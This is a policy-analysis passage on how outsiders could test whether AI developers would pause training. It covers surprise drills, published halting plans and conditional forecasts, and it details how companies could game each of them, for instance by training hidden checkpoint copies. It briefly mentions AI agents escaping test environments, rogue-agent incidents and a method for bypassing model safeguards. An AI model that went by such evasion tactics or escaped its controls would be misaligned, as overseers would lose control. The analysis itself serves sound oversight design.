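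The inspector general also heard accounts of cheating at Oak Ridge, where Y-12 is, that went back to the mid-1980s. Guards said managers had learned in advance which building and wall the attackers would target, and had replaced weaker guards with better ones for the day. They also said some guards had disabled the sensors that registered laser "hits" by putting the batteries in backwards or smearing the sensors with mud or Vaseline. These were recollections, some of them old, but they show many ways people can corrupt a test when they know what is coming and have a stake in the result.

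Commercial nuclear plants had a milder version of the problem. The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found in 2003 that plants had used more guards or barriers during mock attacks than they normally did. The mock attackers still found significant weaknesses at nearly half of the plants they tested in the 1990s. As with the easy test described earlier, the failures were informative even though many passes were not.

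Hospital drills raise the different question of whether an honest drill predicts performance in a real emergency. For their review, *Effectiveness of hospital staff mass-casualty incident training methods* (2004), Hsu and colleagues found only 21 usable studies, most with serious design flaws. Disaster drills familiarised staff with procedures and exposed problems in communication, triage and patient movement, but the review did not establish that hospitals that drill well also perform well in real disasters.

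Real disasters are too rare and too varied to easily show whether drills help. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, every wounded person who reached a hospital alive survived, and many people credited the city's earlier exercises. But Boston also had several major trauma centres close to the finish line, and extra staff were on hand because the bombs went off near a change of shift, so nobody can say how much the drills contributed.

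On this evidence, a pause drill would be good at finding faults, provided that the developer doesn't know too much about it in advance. A good result would be much weaker evidence that the developer would pause at a real trigger. Mock attacks don't provide evidence about willingness either, because they test a guard's skill and not whether he would stay at his post under real fire.

### How a developer could game a drill

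A developer could schedule the drill for a week when it is between large runs or waiting for new chips. To prevent this, an outsider could draw the date at random from days when a large run is well under way. The outsider would need to know the training schedule, which companies guard closely. A company might also call off the drill at the last minute and cite an urgent customer need, so cancellations should count as failures unless the observer agreed to them beforehand.

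In a drill, a company could stop an unimportant run and describe it as a major one. The rules can prevent this by defining the target as whichever run is using the most chips when the order arrives. To stop the company from splitting its main run into several smaller ones, the rules could also require at least half of all the chips used for training to go idle or switch to permitted work.

Moving the work elsewhere is harder to catch. Large developers use data centres in several places and rent computing from more than one cloud company, so engineers could copy the checkpoint to another cluster and continue training there. The observer can record a digital fingerprint of the checkpoint at the halt and check that the run resumes from the same file. That would expose a company that swapped in a later version, but not one that trained a hidden copy. To find a hidden copy, the observer would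 have to compare chip use and cloud bills across every site before and during the hold. Even then, the only clue might be a model that was suspiciously good soon after the restart.

A company can also rehearse for an announced drill until it runs perfectly, with its best engineers at their desks and a checkpoint saved a minute earlier, much as Y-12's managers were said to have picked their best guards. Unannounced drills prevent most of this, especially if some happen at night or on a weekend and use whoever is on duty. The order to pause can also come from different sources, such as a monitoring alert, a junior engineer or a board member. A drill is hard to keep secret from everyone, because somebody senior must know that the order is a test in case it causes damage. The observer should ask afterwards who knew what, and when.

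### Objections

The most obvious objection is that a company could reasonably resent spending $183 million on a rehearsal instead of on safeguards that would make a pause unnecessary. But most of what a drill shows about ability comes in the first few hours. An unannounced one-day stop of the same run would cost about $13 million, including a day's delayed sales, and would test the alarm, the order, the list of runs and the search for stray copies. A developer needs the longer hold mainly to show willingness and to see whether staff and rented computing cause trouble after the first week. It could do a one-day stop several times a year and a long hold once every year or two.

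Rivals would also gain ground during a drill. Two weeks is 15% of a three-month lead, and a company that held such drills every few months might lose its position to one that held none. Developers could reduce this problem by all agreeing to pause for the same number of days each year. Alaga and Schuett warn that agreements to pause together may break antitrust law, and an agreement on drills could raise the same issue unless a regulator organised it. Without an agreement, the companies that most need testing are the least likely to volunteer. These problems weaken the case for long drills more than for short ones, since a day is about 1% of a three-month lead.

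Short stops might also become a substitute for long ones. Legislators could take a record of successful drills as proof that a company would pause for as long as necessary, and staff would learn that every pause ends on schedule. The outsider could partly fix this by randomly choosing the length of the hold, from a day to four weeks, as well as its date, and telling the company only when the hold is over. Managers would then have to plan without an end date, as they would at a real trigger, though everyone would still know that the hold could not last more than four weeks. It would also help if companies published how long each halt took and which jobs it missed, rather than just announcing that they had passed.

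### Ability and willingness

A drill best answers the second of the five questions from section 2, because an outsider can set the timing. On the third, an observer could publish how long the halt took and which jobs kept running, and this would reveal little of commercial value. A drill does worse on the other three. If being believed is worth $2 billion, as in the earlier example, a $183 million hold is worth paying for whether or not the developer is committed. The stakes are about a thirteenth of those of a six-month pause. A developer can also cancel the drill or withdraw its promise to run drills at all.

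Even with better rules, a drill would also not test how a company decides whether a model is dangerous. Karnofsky described great pressure at Anthropic to conclude that its models lacked the abilities that would require a pause, and executives feel no such pressure when everyone knows that the order is a rehearsal. A company could stop its largest training run without error in every drill and still decide, when faced with real signs of danger, that the evidence was too weak to require a pause.

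Ability still matters a great deal to whether a company would pause. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 60% chance that a company could stop all the relevant work promptly and a 50% chance that it would be willing to, and treats the two as independent. The chance that the company would pause, once it had recognised the trigger, is then 30%. A successful two-week hold might raise the outsider's estimate of ability to 95% and of willingness to 59%, which makes the chance of a pause 56%. Raising only the ability estimate would make it 48%, and raising only the willingness estimate would make it 35%. The unannounced one-day stop should give nearly all of the increase in the ability estimate, with about a fourteenth of the lost work.

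## What would a published plan for stopping show?

Writing a halting plan would be a small burden for a frontier developer compared with a two-week hold, yet none is known to have published a full one. Most have published only a sentence or two about pausing in a safety framework, and some of these clauses commit the company to much less than a casual reader would think.

### What developers have put in writing

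In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk, scored the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria taken from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each company a percentage on each criterion, with the passages they relied on and their reasons. One criterion is whether the company has a policy to put development on hold. The best score on it was 50%, and eight of the twelve companies scored 25% or less.

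METR had counted eight frameworks with conditions for halting development. Only four companies scored above 25% on SaferAI's criterion, so at least four of the eight must have written their conditions very loosely. SaferAI found that most companies describe major steps such as pausing with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and that readers often cannot tell who has the final say. The median company scored zero on having an executive responsible for risk.

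The researchers acknowledge that scoring takes judgement and that a company's conduct may differ from its documents. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34% against a median of 18%, but in February 2026 it replaced the text that score was based on, and its mark for pausing would probably be lower today. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its framework too.

Frameworks also include little about stopping a model that is already running. Anthropic's July 2026 policy has detailed rules for risk reports and outside reviews, but its main sections contain no procedure for shutting down a model in use. OpenAI described its stopping system in a separate post. Governments have left a similar gap. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe and Asia, and found none that fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve,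 or when operation may resume.

### Anthropic's promise and its rewrite

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training" if one proved necessary. It would use the pause to finish the missing safeguards, and its partners would keep access to the models they already had. This is probably the closest a frontier developer has come to promising a plan for stopping. No public document shows how much money Anthropic set aside, if any, or what its staff would have done during a pause.

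In May 2025 Anthropic still described its policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy, and the main promise to delay is now in a new appendix on competitors. The promise applies when Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

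The lead clause applies only to highly capable models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that coincide with a doubling in the pace of AI progress that automated research plausibly caused. It would not apply to a model that could help a well-funded team design a new pathogen but met neither condition.

The lead also limits how long a pause could last. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead, considers a one-month lead too small to be significant, and needs six months to finish its safeguards. The clause would hold the model back for two months and then lapse, with four months of work still to do.

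Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. One was the grey zone that Karnofsky described. Another was that laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are out before the trials end. Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly, and that one company might be unable to put in place some of the safeguards that higher levels seemed to call for. RAND had concluded in a report on protecting model weights that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined those levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the purpose of the policy.

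Anthropic also argues that if one developer pauses and the rest continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. It therefore now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

Two months before the rewrite, SaferAI's researchers warned that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken across the industry. The lead clause could have this effect because at most one company can be clearly ahead. If every developer adopted it, it would bind at most one of them, and none in a close race. Other critics objected that Anthropic had let people believe it would stop alone. The old policy did allow Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers made no similar ones, but Karnofsky accepts that people could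 easily get the stronger impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it.

Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would do little good. But then its old promise described a step its leaders had come to think unwise, and outsiders who relied on it would have been misled about what the company would do.

### Weaker words, more pauses

In the two and a half years before the rewrite, Anthropic announced no pause in training. In the ten months that followed, it held back Mythos until June, paused some training in August and delayed its next pretraining run. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that Anthropic also put off full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones. As far as is publicly known, the policy required none of this. Anthropic had clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it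 saw fit.

Anthropic therefore became more cautious after weakening its text. But this is one company, and its circumstances changed greatly in 2026, when its models became more dangerous, agents escaped from test environments, and politicians started paying attention. It might have paused as often, or more often, under the old wording. Still, the sequence shows that the wording of a pause clause is a poor guide to behaviour and can make a company look either more or less cautious than it is.

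A rough calculation gives the same result. If 30% of committed developers and 50% of uncommitted ones would have weakened their pause clause in Anthropic's position, the rewrite lowers a 50% belief in the company's commitment to 38%. Adding the evidence from the Mythos delay, as estimated in section 4, raises it to 51%.

A developer's leaders can also recommend more caution than the company practises. Amodei recommends that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, and Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days. Its leaders may well think the longer wait sensible only if every developer observes it, but a reader who took the recommendation as a forecast of Anthropic's behaviour would have overestimated its wait by a factor of at least four.

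### What a testable plan would contain

A plan is testable if somebody could find that part of it is false. They could discover that a named person, a sum of money or a contract term does not exist, but they could not show that "we will pause if appropriate" is false.

| Part of the plan | What the developer would write down | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | Who gives the order, who stands in, and who can overrule them | Ask each of them, without warning, what they would do |
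| Runs covered | A rule based on computing power, which also covers use by staff | Compare the rule with the list of running jobs |
| Cash reserve | The amount, the months it would last, and who controls it | Read an auditor's statement |
| Investors and lenders | Terms under which a pause is not a default or a breach | Read the clauses |
| Cloud suppliers | The right to defer or resell computing power | Read the contracts |
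| Customers | Which models stay available, with no promised launch dates | Read the contracts |
| Staff | Pay, treatment of shares, and work during the pause | Interview staff |
| Restart | The evidence required, and who judges it | Read the judge's written finding |
| Amendment | A notice period, with the old text kept public | Compare dated copies |

Anthropic's policy already contains parts of such a plan. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a model may go ahead. The officer also reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, so someone at the company could refuse a deal that would make a pause unaffordable.

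The size of the reserve depends on the sales the company expected during the pause. In the invented example from section 5, a six-month pause costs a developer about $2.4 billion, including $874 million for idle chips that it would have to pay for anyway. If it would otherwise have broken even, it must find $1.5 billion in cash to replace the lost sales. A contract that let it resell half the idle computing power at cost would cut that to about $1.1 billion. If the plan included neither a reserve nor a resale right, the company would have to raise over a billion dollars during the pause, from investors who might prefer that the pause ended.

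Events in June 2026 show why the customer and restart terms matter. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after Fable's public release. The government pointed to a method for bypassing the models' safeguards. According to Perez, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July, after training a classifier that blocked the method. Writing a plan for partial withdrawal would have revealed the sorting problem beforehand. Anthropic also had a clear test for restoring access, which was whether the classifier blocked the method. A restart rule for a pause in training would be harder to write, because the developer may not know what would make the model safe.

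### Why staff make a pause costlier

An AI company that pauses may lose employees as well as sales and the use of its chips. These companies pay senior researchers largely in shares, which may lose value if the next model is late. Many researchers joined to train the largest models, which they couldn't do during a pause. Rivals that haven't paused can offer them both money and large models to train, and each departure slows the company further when it restarts. Executives who foresee this have another reason to conclude that no pause is necessary, and the staff who advise them on the evidence also own shares.

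A board that ordered a long pause might face a mass threat to quit, as OpenAI's board did when it dismissed Altman in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Many of them stood to gain from a planned sale of shares at a valuation of $86 billion, though they also had other reasons, including loyalty to Altman and anger at how little the board explained.

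A plan can reduce this cost by promising to keep paying staff, compensating them for part of the loss on their shares, and naming the safety and security work they would move to. Another proposal is for staff to pledge to stay through a pause, or to resign if the company breaks its word. Few people want to make such a promise alone, so each pledge takes effect only when enough others have signed. Suppose 120 of a company's 200 senior researchers pledge to resign if it trains past a trigger. If losing each one would cost the company $10 million, breaking its promise would cost it $1.2 billion. That is about the cost of a three-month pause in the earlier example, so the threat might deter a company from dodging a short pause but probably not a six-month one.

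A staff pledge to resign constrains the company, but it would work badly if staff disagreed about whether the trigger had been reached, and the company could spend months replacing the signatories. Staff are also free to break the pledge. The employees' petition of July 2026, whose signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Google DeepMind's Shane Legg, asked for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier", whereas a pledge would commit its signatories to act themselves.

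### A shared number as the trigger

Most thresholds in today's frameworks depend on judgement, such as whether a model gives novices "significant" help. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a more measurable kind on 22 November 2026. Developers would agree on limits that none of them would cross until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, so each limit would also set the condition for restarting. His example is a successor to the tools that now read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

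Pachocki suggests basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The test shows the model a passage piece by piece and records the probability *p* it gave to each piece that came next. The log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, so lower is better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures on its main test set as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to solve open mathematics problems. If these use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4 typically gave the piece that came next a probability of about 40%, and the later model about 47%. Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, or roughly 50%. A Brazilian report, Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), notes that this range is an extrapolation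 and not the ceiling he wants.

A company cannot easily argue its way around a perplexity limit once everyone has agreed on the test. But Pachocki concedes that developers use different training data and test sets, that perplexity does not directly measure what a model can do, and that letting a model reason at length makes it more capable without changing its perplexity. A developer could therefore stop just short of the limit and put its computing power into post-training. OpenAI's figures also come from its private code, so nobody outside the company can reproduce them.

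The proposal is so far weak evidence of OpenAI's willingness to pause. Publishing the figures gave competitors some useful information, as Pachocki acknowledged. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he named neither a first limit nor a date, and no other developer is known to have agreed. Like Anthropic's lead clause, the proposal depends on what rivals do. OpenAI would reveal more by naming the figure at which it would stop if nobody else joined.

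### What banks' plans have shown

Large US banks have been writing plans for their own failure for more than a decade. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required them to file resolution plans, often called living wills, showing how they could fail in an orderly way under ordinary bankruptcy law. They filed the first in 2012. In April 2016 the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly rejected the plans of five of the eight largest US banks: Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. The two regulators disagreed about Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, and neither rejected Citigroup's plan.

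These banks had lawyers, money and nearly four years of practice, and most still could not produce a plan that satisfied well-informed regulators. At JPMorgan Chase, for example, the regulators doubted whether cash would reach the subsidiaries that needed it. The published parts of the plans would not have revealed this problem. The regulators could also punish a bank for a bad plan. In December 2016 they found that Wells Fargo had still not fixed its plan, and barred it from setting up new international banking units or buying non-bank businesses until it did. The bank satisfied them the following April.

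The case of Credit Suisse shows that authorities may not use a plan even when it is workable. Swiss regulators had prepared to rescue the bank by turning its bonds into shares and restructuring it. When customers withdrew their money in March 2023, the government instead arranged over a weekend for its rival UBS to buy it for 3 billion francs, with public guarantees. Switzerland's finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said that following the plan was legally possible but would have caused considerable economic damage. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, later concluded that the authorities could have carried out the plan.

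The authorities may have chosen well, and having a workable alternative may have helped them bargain. But they still set aside a tested plan on the day because another option looked less harmful. An AI developer at a trigger would face a similar temptation, since it could always release the model with hurried safeguards. The AI case is harder because the company that stands to lose from a halting plan would also control it, whereas public officials controlled the Swiss plan.

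### How a developer could game a plan

A company could most easily game this test by publishing boilerplate, such as forty pages on its values, governance and commitment to safety with no checkable facts. Reviewers can deal with this by considering only names, sums, dates and contract terms, and by treating a missing item as a failure.

Escape clauses are harder to judge, because some are reasonable. OpenAI's exception for careless rivals and Anthropic's for a lost lead both let the company decide whether they apply. A plan could require the company to publish its evidence and get someone else's agreement before using an exception. Anthropic has adopted part of this. If it justifies going ahead largely by comparing its risks with those of rivals, it must publish its analysis of the competition, and both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve. The trust's members have no financial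 stake in Anthropic and help choose the company's directors.

A company can also quietly revise the plan when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. It records each change and keeps old versions public, but it may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. The board approves changes after consulting the trust, which cannot veto them. A better rule would require ninety days' notice of any weakening and keep models already in training under the old terms, so that a company could not loosen the conditions for stopping just after a model had met them. Stricter changes could take effect immediately.

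None of this binds a company willing to accept some embarrassment, but large enough legal penalties could. California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The six-month pause in the earlier example would cost more than two thousand times the maximum fine for one violation. The fine also gives developers a reason to write their frameworks vaguely.

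A developer would have to give someone else rights over its plan to make it binding. It could place the cash reserve with a trustee, who would pay it to a safety research fund if the developer trained past the trigger, much like the deposit in section 2. It could also require consent from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, or an equivalent body, before weakening the plan. Lenders and shareholders could agree in writing not to sue over a pause that followed the plan. Investors might demand a better price for accepting such terms, and the developer's agreement to that price would help make the plan believable.

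### The five questions applied

The table compares a typical pause clause with a detailed halting plan that includes a funded reserve, requires outside consent for changes, and gives a reviewer access to the contracts. No such plan exists yet, so the answers in the last column are guesses about how one would work.

| | Pause clause as now written | Detailed and funded halting plan |
|---|---|---|
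| Would it cost an uncommitted developer more than it gains? | No, it is almost free to write | Probably, if the developer forfeits the reserve for a breach |
| Does someone else fix the timing or baseline? | No | Partly, if the reviewer sets the required contents |
| Can outsiders see the result? | They can see the words but not the preparation | Mostly, through the reviewer |
| Are the stakes close to those at the trigger? | No | Closer, depending on the size of the reserve |
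| Are the terms safe from change by the developer? | No | Yes, if changes need outside consent |

Perhaps 60% of committed developers would publish a strong pause clause, and 50% of uncommitted ones. Publishing one would then raise the estimated chance that a developer is committed from 50% to only 55%. If 50% of committed developers and 20% of uncommitted ones would publish the detailed plan, publishing it would raise that chance from 50% to 71%, and declining to would lower it to 38%. On these guessed figures, half of committed developers would decline, because their contracts are confidential, because they would rather spend the reserve on safeguards, or because they fear that a rival would learn how long they could hold out.

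Most of the difference comes from the reserve and the consent rule. Without either, the same published plan would still be a useful procedure for the company's staff, but it would give outsiders little more reason to believe in the company's commitment than a clause would.

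## What would forecasts registered in advance show?

Besides asking a developer for a halting plan, people can register predictions that nobody can change later. One form is the pre-registered conditional forecast, in which outsiders estimate what a named developer would do if a trigger were reached. The other is a lodged schedule, in which the developer writes down when it plans to start its next large training run and how it would respond to certain problems, then publishes the document or seals it with a third party. If the developer later announces a delay, others can compare it with the schedule.

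Filing a schedule can count as a test because the developer itself has to act. An outsider's forecast requires nothing of the developer, and it adds evidence only if the forecasters know something other people don't. Such forecasts are mainly useful for making opinions about a company precise enough to be proved wrong.

### A question somebody could score

In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a Critical model during development. The invented question below turns that promise into something forecasters can predict.

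| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Event | By 31 December 2027, a panel of three named biosecurity specialists reports that an OpenAI model meets the April 2025 framework's definition of Critical in biology, and that OpenAI's safeguards do not sufficiently minimise the risk |
| Deadline | 14 days after the report |
| What counts as stopping | OpenAI ends all training of the model and its successors, and all staff use except safety and security testing, for 60 days or until the panel finds the safeguards sufficient. Delaying the release is not enough. A stop that began up to 30 days before the report counts |
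| Who judges | The panel, by majority, from OpenAI's records of running jobs. If OpenAI withholds the records, the answer is no |
| If the event never comes | The organiser voids the question and scores nobody, but keeps the forecasts public |

The forecast's wording specifies the April 2025 text because OpenAI has said it is rewriting the framework. The forecast event includes inadequate safeguards because declaring a model Critical does not necessarily require a developer to pause, as OpenAI's announcement about Astra showed.

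The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. Suppose Ana gives a 70% chance that OpenAI would stop and Ben gives 20%. If OpenAI stops, Ana scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 and Ben scores (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. If it doesn't, Ana scores 0.49 and Ben scores 0.04. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

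Under this rule, forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is *q* but reports *p* expects a score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is smallest when *p* = *q*.

That incentive fails when the forecaster gains from what people believe, as a developer would if it forecast its own behaviour. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules for experts who have a stake in the decision they advise on, but such a rule would be very expensive here. Suppose a company privately thinks there is a 20% chance that it would pause, and claims 90%. The lie adds 0.7² = 0.49 to its expected score. If being believed is worth $2 billion and the trigger has a 10% chance of arriving, the fine would have to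 be about $41 billion per point to make the lie unprofitable. No company would agree to that, so a developer's forecast of its own behaviour is little more reliable than a promise to pause.

### Whether forecasters expected the halts of 2026

Volunteers on the forecasting site Metaculus have estimated the chance of a pause since 2023. *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023) covered pauses by three developers in response to dangerous capabilities. *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (Metaculus, 2024) required a halt to every training run above some size. Manifold, where people trade with play money, copied that question as Manifold's *[Metaculus] Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause*. It also hosts *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments (as of Oct. 28 2023) cause them*,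 on whether Anthropic's policy would make the company pause for a month.

On Kalshi, an exchange where people trade with real money, the price of a contract that pays $1 is roughly the probability that traders assign to the event. Kalshi's *AIPAUSE* contract pays out if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind pauses development or training of any model, or any other AI research, for safety reasons. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reports the view last October of traders on Polymarket, a similar exchange.

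| Pause in question | Platform and date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any model, for dangerous capabilities, before 2025 | Metaculus, 52 forecasters | Not recorded here | No, for all three developers |
| All runs above some size, before 2026 | Metaculus, 85 forecasters, later 129 | 2.5%, later 0.1% | No such announcement known |
| The same | Manifold, May 2025 | 12% | The same |
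| One month, because of Anthropic's 2023 security commitments | Manifold, February and October 2025 | 21%, then 11% | Still open in October 2025 |
| Any of four developers, before 2027 | Kalshi, June 2026 | 10% to 13% | OpenAI halted training in July |
| Anthropic, by the end of October 2026 | Polymarket, 10 October 2026 | 40% | Anthropic disclosed a delayed run on 26 October |

The halts surprised most forecasters. ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* shows Kalshi's price at 10% on 3 June, and Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* shows 13% on 8 June. Weeks later, OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks, which Fortune reported as a pause and which seems to meet the contract's terms. If an event happens, a 13% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.76, far worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. But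 events with a 13% chance happen about one time in eight, so one miss is weak evidence that the traders were wrong.

The price also doesn't show whether traders thought that OpenAI would readily stop after an attack like July's but that such an attack was unlikely, or thought that no developer would stop for anything. A conditional question on whether a developer would halt training if its agents broke into another company would have separated these views, but nobody is known to have registered one.

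By October the traders had changed their minds. A 40% chance for one company in three weeks implies a daily chance of a pause about 35 times as high as a 13% chance for four companies over seven months does. The comparison is rough because the two exchanges may define a pause differently, but it suggests that the forecasts followed the developers' behaviour instead of anticipating it.

The closest thing to a conditional forecast on pausing came from a Metaculus contest. Twenty-eight forecasters estimated the chance that a developer would pause training because of dangerous capabilities. They gave 3% if a language model passed a test of autonomous replication and adaptation (the ability to acquire resources and copy itself) before 2025, and 1% if none did. No model passed, so Metaculus annulled the 3% forecast, and its accuracy can't be checked.

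Anthropic's conduct in 2026 made the Manifold question on its security commitments hard to resolve. The question's author and Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, are supposed to agree on whether the company's 2023 commitments caused a delay. Anthropic did postpone pretraining for more than a month to protect its weights, which is the kind of delay the question was about. But it had already replaced the 2023 commitments, in what GovAI called the policy's most significant update yet, so Hubinger and the question's author could reasonably decide that those commitments didn't cause the delay.

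### Why the developer should not declare the trigger

Conditioning a forecast on a public fact, such as a developer's announcement that its model has crossed a threshold, might avoid these problems but introduces a worse one, because a developer that does not want to pause will avoid making the announcement. Section 3 described the pressure on Anthropic's staff to judge its models below the threshold.

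Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 models reach a trigger. Half belong to committed developers, who announce every trigger and pause. The other half belong to uncommitted developers, who announce half of their triggers and never pause. Then 50 of the 75 announced triggers lead to a pause, or 67%, compared with 50% of all triggers. If uncommitted developers announce only one trigger in ten, 50 of 55 announced triggers lead to a pause, or 91%. If, in addition, only 20 of the 100 models belong to committed developers, 71% of announced triggers and 20% of all triggers lead to a pause.

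A forecaster could perfectly predict what developers do after they announce reaching a trigger and still badly mislead anyone who wanted to know what developers do whenever they reach one. The more often uncommitted developers hide that they have reached a trigger, the more willing to pause the industry appears.

The solution is to have someone other than the developer measure the condition. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* argues that OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement is too permissive, lacks measurable indicators and contains an escape hatch. It proposes that developers halt when an independent body finds that a model's METR time horizon has passed two months. The horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR said in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with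 the tasks it then had, so applying a two-month limit would require much longer tasks.

Outside measurement doesn't fully remove the problem either, because a developer can keep evaluators away from its strongest model. A forecast can encourage this. If respected forecasters gave a 90% chance that a company would have to stop after an adverse report, its executives would have more reason to prevent the report. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) analyses forecasts that affect both the condition and the outcome. Organisers should therefore pair the conditional question with an unconditional one about whether the company will give the panel access to every model above a stated size.

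### What a conditional forecast leaves out

Legislators would also want to know whether a step they could take, such as requiring outside evaluators, would cause more pauses. A conditional forecast gives the chance of a pause in cases where outside evaluators are required, which may be quite different from the effect of requiring them.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Conditional Markets*, shows how traders can produce such forecasts, using the example of troop movements and war. One contract pays $1 if the troops move, and another pays $1 if the troops move and war follows. The price of the second divided by the price of the first is traders' estimate of the chance of war if the troops move. Similarly, if a contract on a company reaching a trigger costs 10 cents, and one on its reaching the trigger and pausing costs 3 cents, traders put the chance of a pause at the trigger at 30%.

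Hanson lists "decision selection bias" among the problems with these markets. *Decision Selection Bias*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, illustrates it with a company whose board may dismiss the chief executive. Traders can estimate the share price if she goes and if she stays. But if the board knows something traders don't, its decision reveals information, and the estimates reflect that as well as the effect of dismissing her. The price conditional on dismissal might be low only because boards dismiss people when a company is in trouble.

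The employees' petition of July 2026 shows how conditional forecasts could mislead people about what causes pauses. Fortune (2026) reports that some in the industry saw the training pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI as a direct result of the petition. It also reports that the wave of incidents with rogue agents prompted the petition, and those incidents gave the companies their own reason to pause. A forecaster in June should therefore have given a higher chance of a pause if employees organised a petition than if they did not, even if she thought petitions have no effect.

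People disagree about how serious the flaw is. Hanson has proposed futarchy, a system of government that would use conditional markets to choose policies. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the blogger Dynomight, argues that this doesn't work because the markets reveal correlations, not causes. Hanson's reply on Overcoming Bias, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, repeats his remedies, which are to let people with access to the decision-makers' information trade freely and to have the decision-makers announce the timing just before they decide. Prices conditional on the decision being made at random also avoid the bias.

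A regulator could use that last remedy by drawing lots to decide which models a panel will examine. Nothing about the developer would influence the draw, so forecasts conditional on it would estimate the effect of the examination. Random selection can also encourage honest forecasts. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) finds that forecasters have reason to report truthfully as long as they trust that every option has some chance of selection. But the regulator would have to follow the draw, even if the model that worried it most was not selected.

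### Few events, thin markets and insiders

No frontier developer is publicly known to have had a Critical model with inadequate safeguards, so nobody has a track record of forecasting what a developer would do in that situation. A few cases would not provide much of a track record. Suppose developers pause half the time, and one forecaster always says 50% while an overconfident one always says 80%. The overconfident forecaster has a 19% chance of the better total score after five triggers and a 2% chance after forty, but there may never be forty triggers.

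Markets on pauses are also small. Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market* reports that trading on Kalshi's pause contract had reached $27,258 by February 2026, fourteen months after it opened. ClearMarket recorded $4 of trading in the day to 3 June. One person with a few hundred dollars could probably have moved that price, and few people would have thought correcting it was worth their time. By contrast, Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI* reports that bets on one OpenAI release reached nearly $10 million in a week.

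A company's employees know the most about whether it would stop. Kalshi bars them, along with anyone else who holds confidential information, from trading on the contract, and Drew reports that companies are also rushing to prevent such bets. The bans are understandable, since an employee who had bet against a pause would profit from arguing against one. But the bans rule out Hanson's first remedy, and they leave prices to be set by people who mostly learn of a halt when everyone else does.

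Developers can also influence how a question resolves. *GPT-6 Release Date Odds* (Hari, 2026) describes two Kalshi contracts on OpenAI's next model. On 2 September traders gave a 98% to 99% chance that OpenAI would release Astra before October, but only 87% to 89% that it would release a model called GPT-6 or greater. The gap of about ten points was the chance that OpenAI would choose another name. A company could similarly call a pause "extended testing" to avoid alarming investors, or call routine maintenance a safety pause to gain credit.

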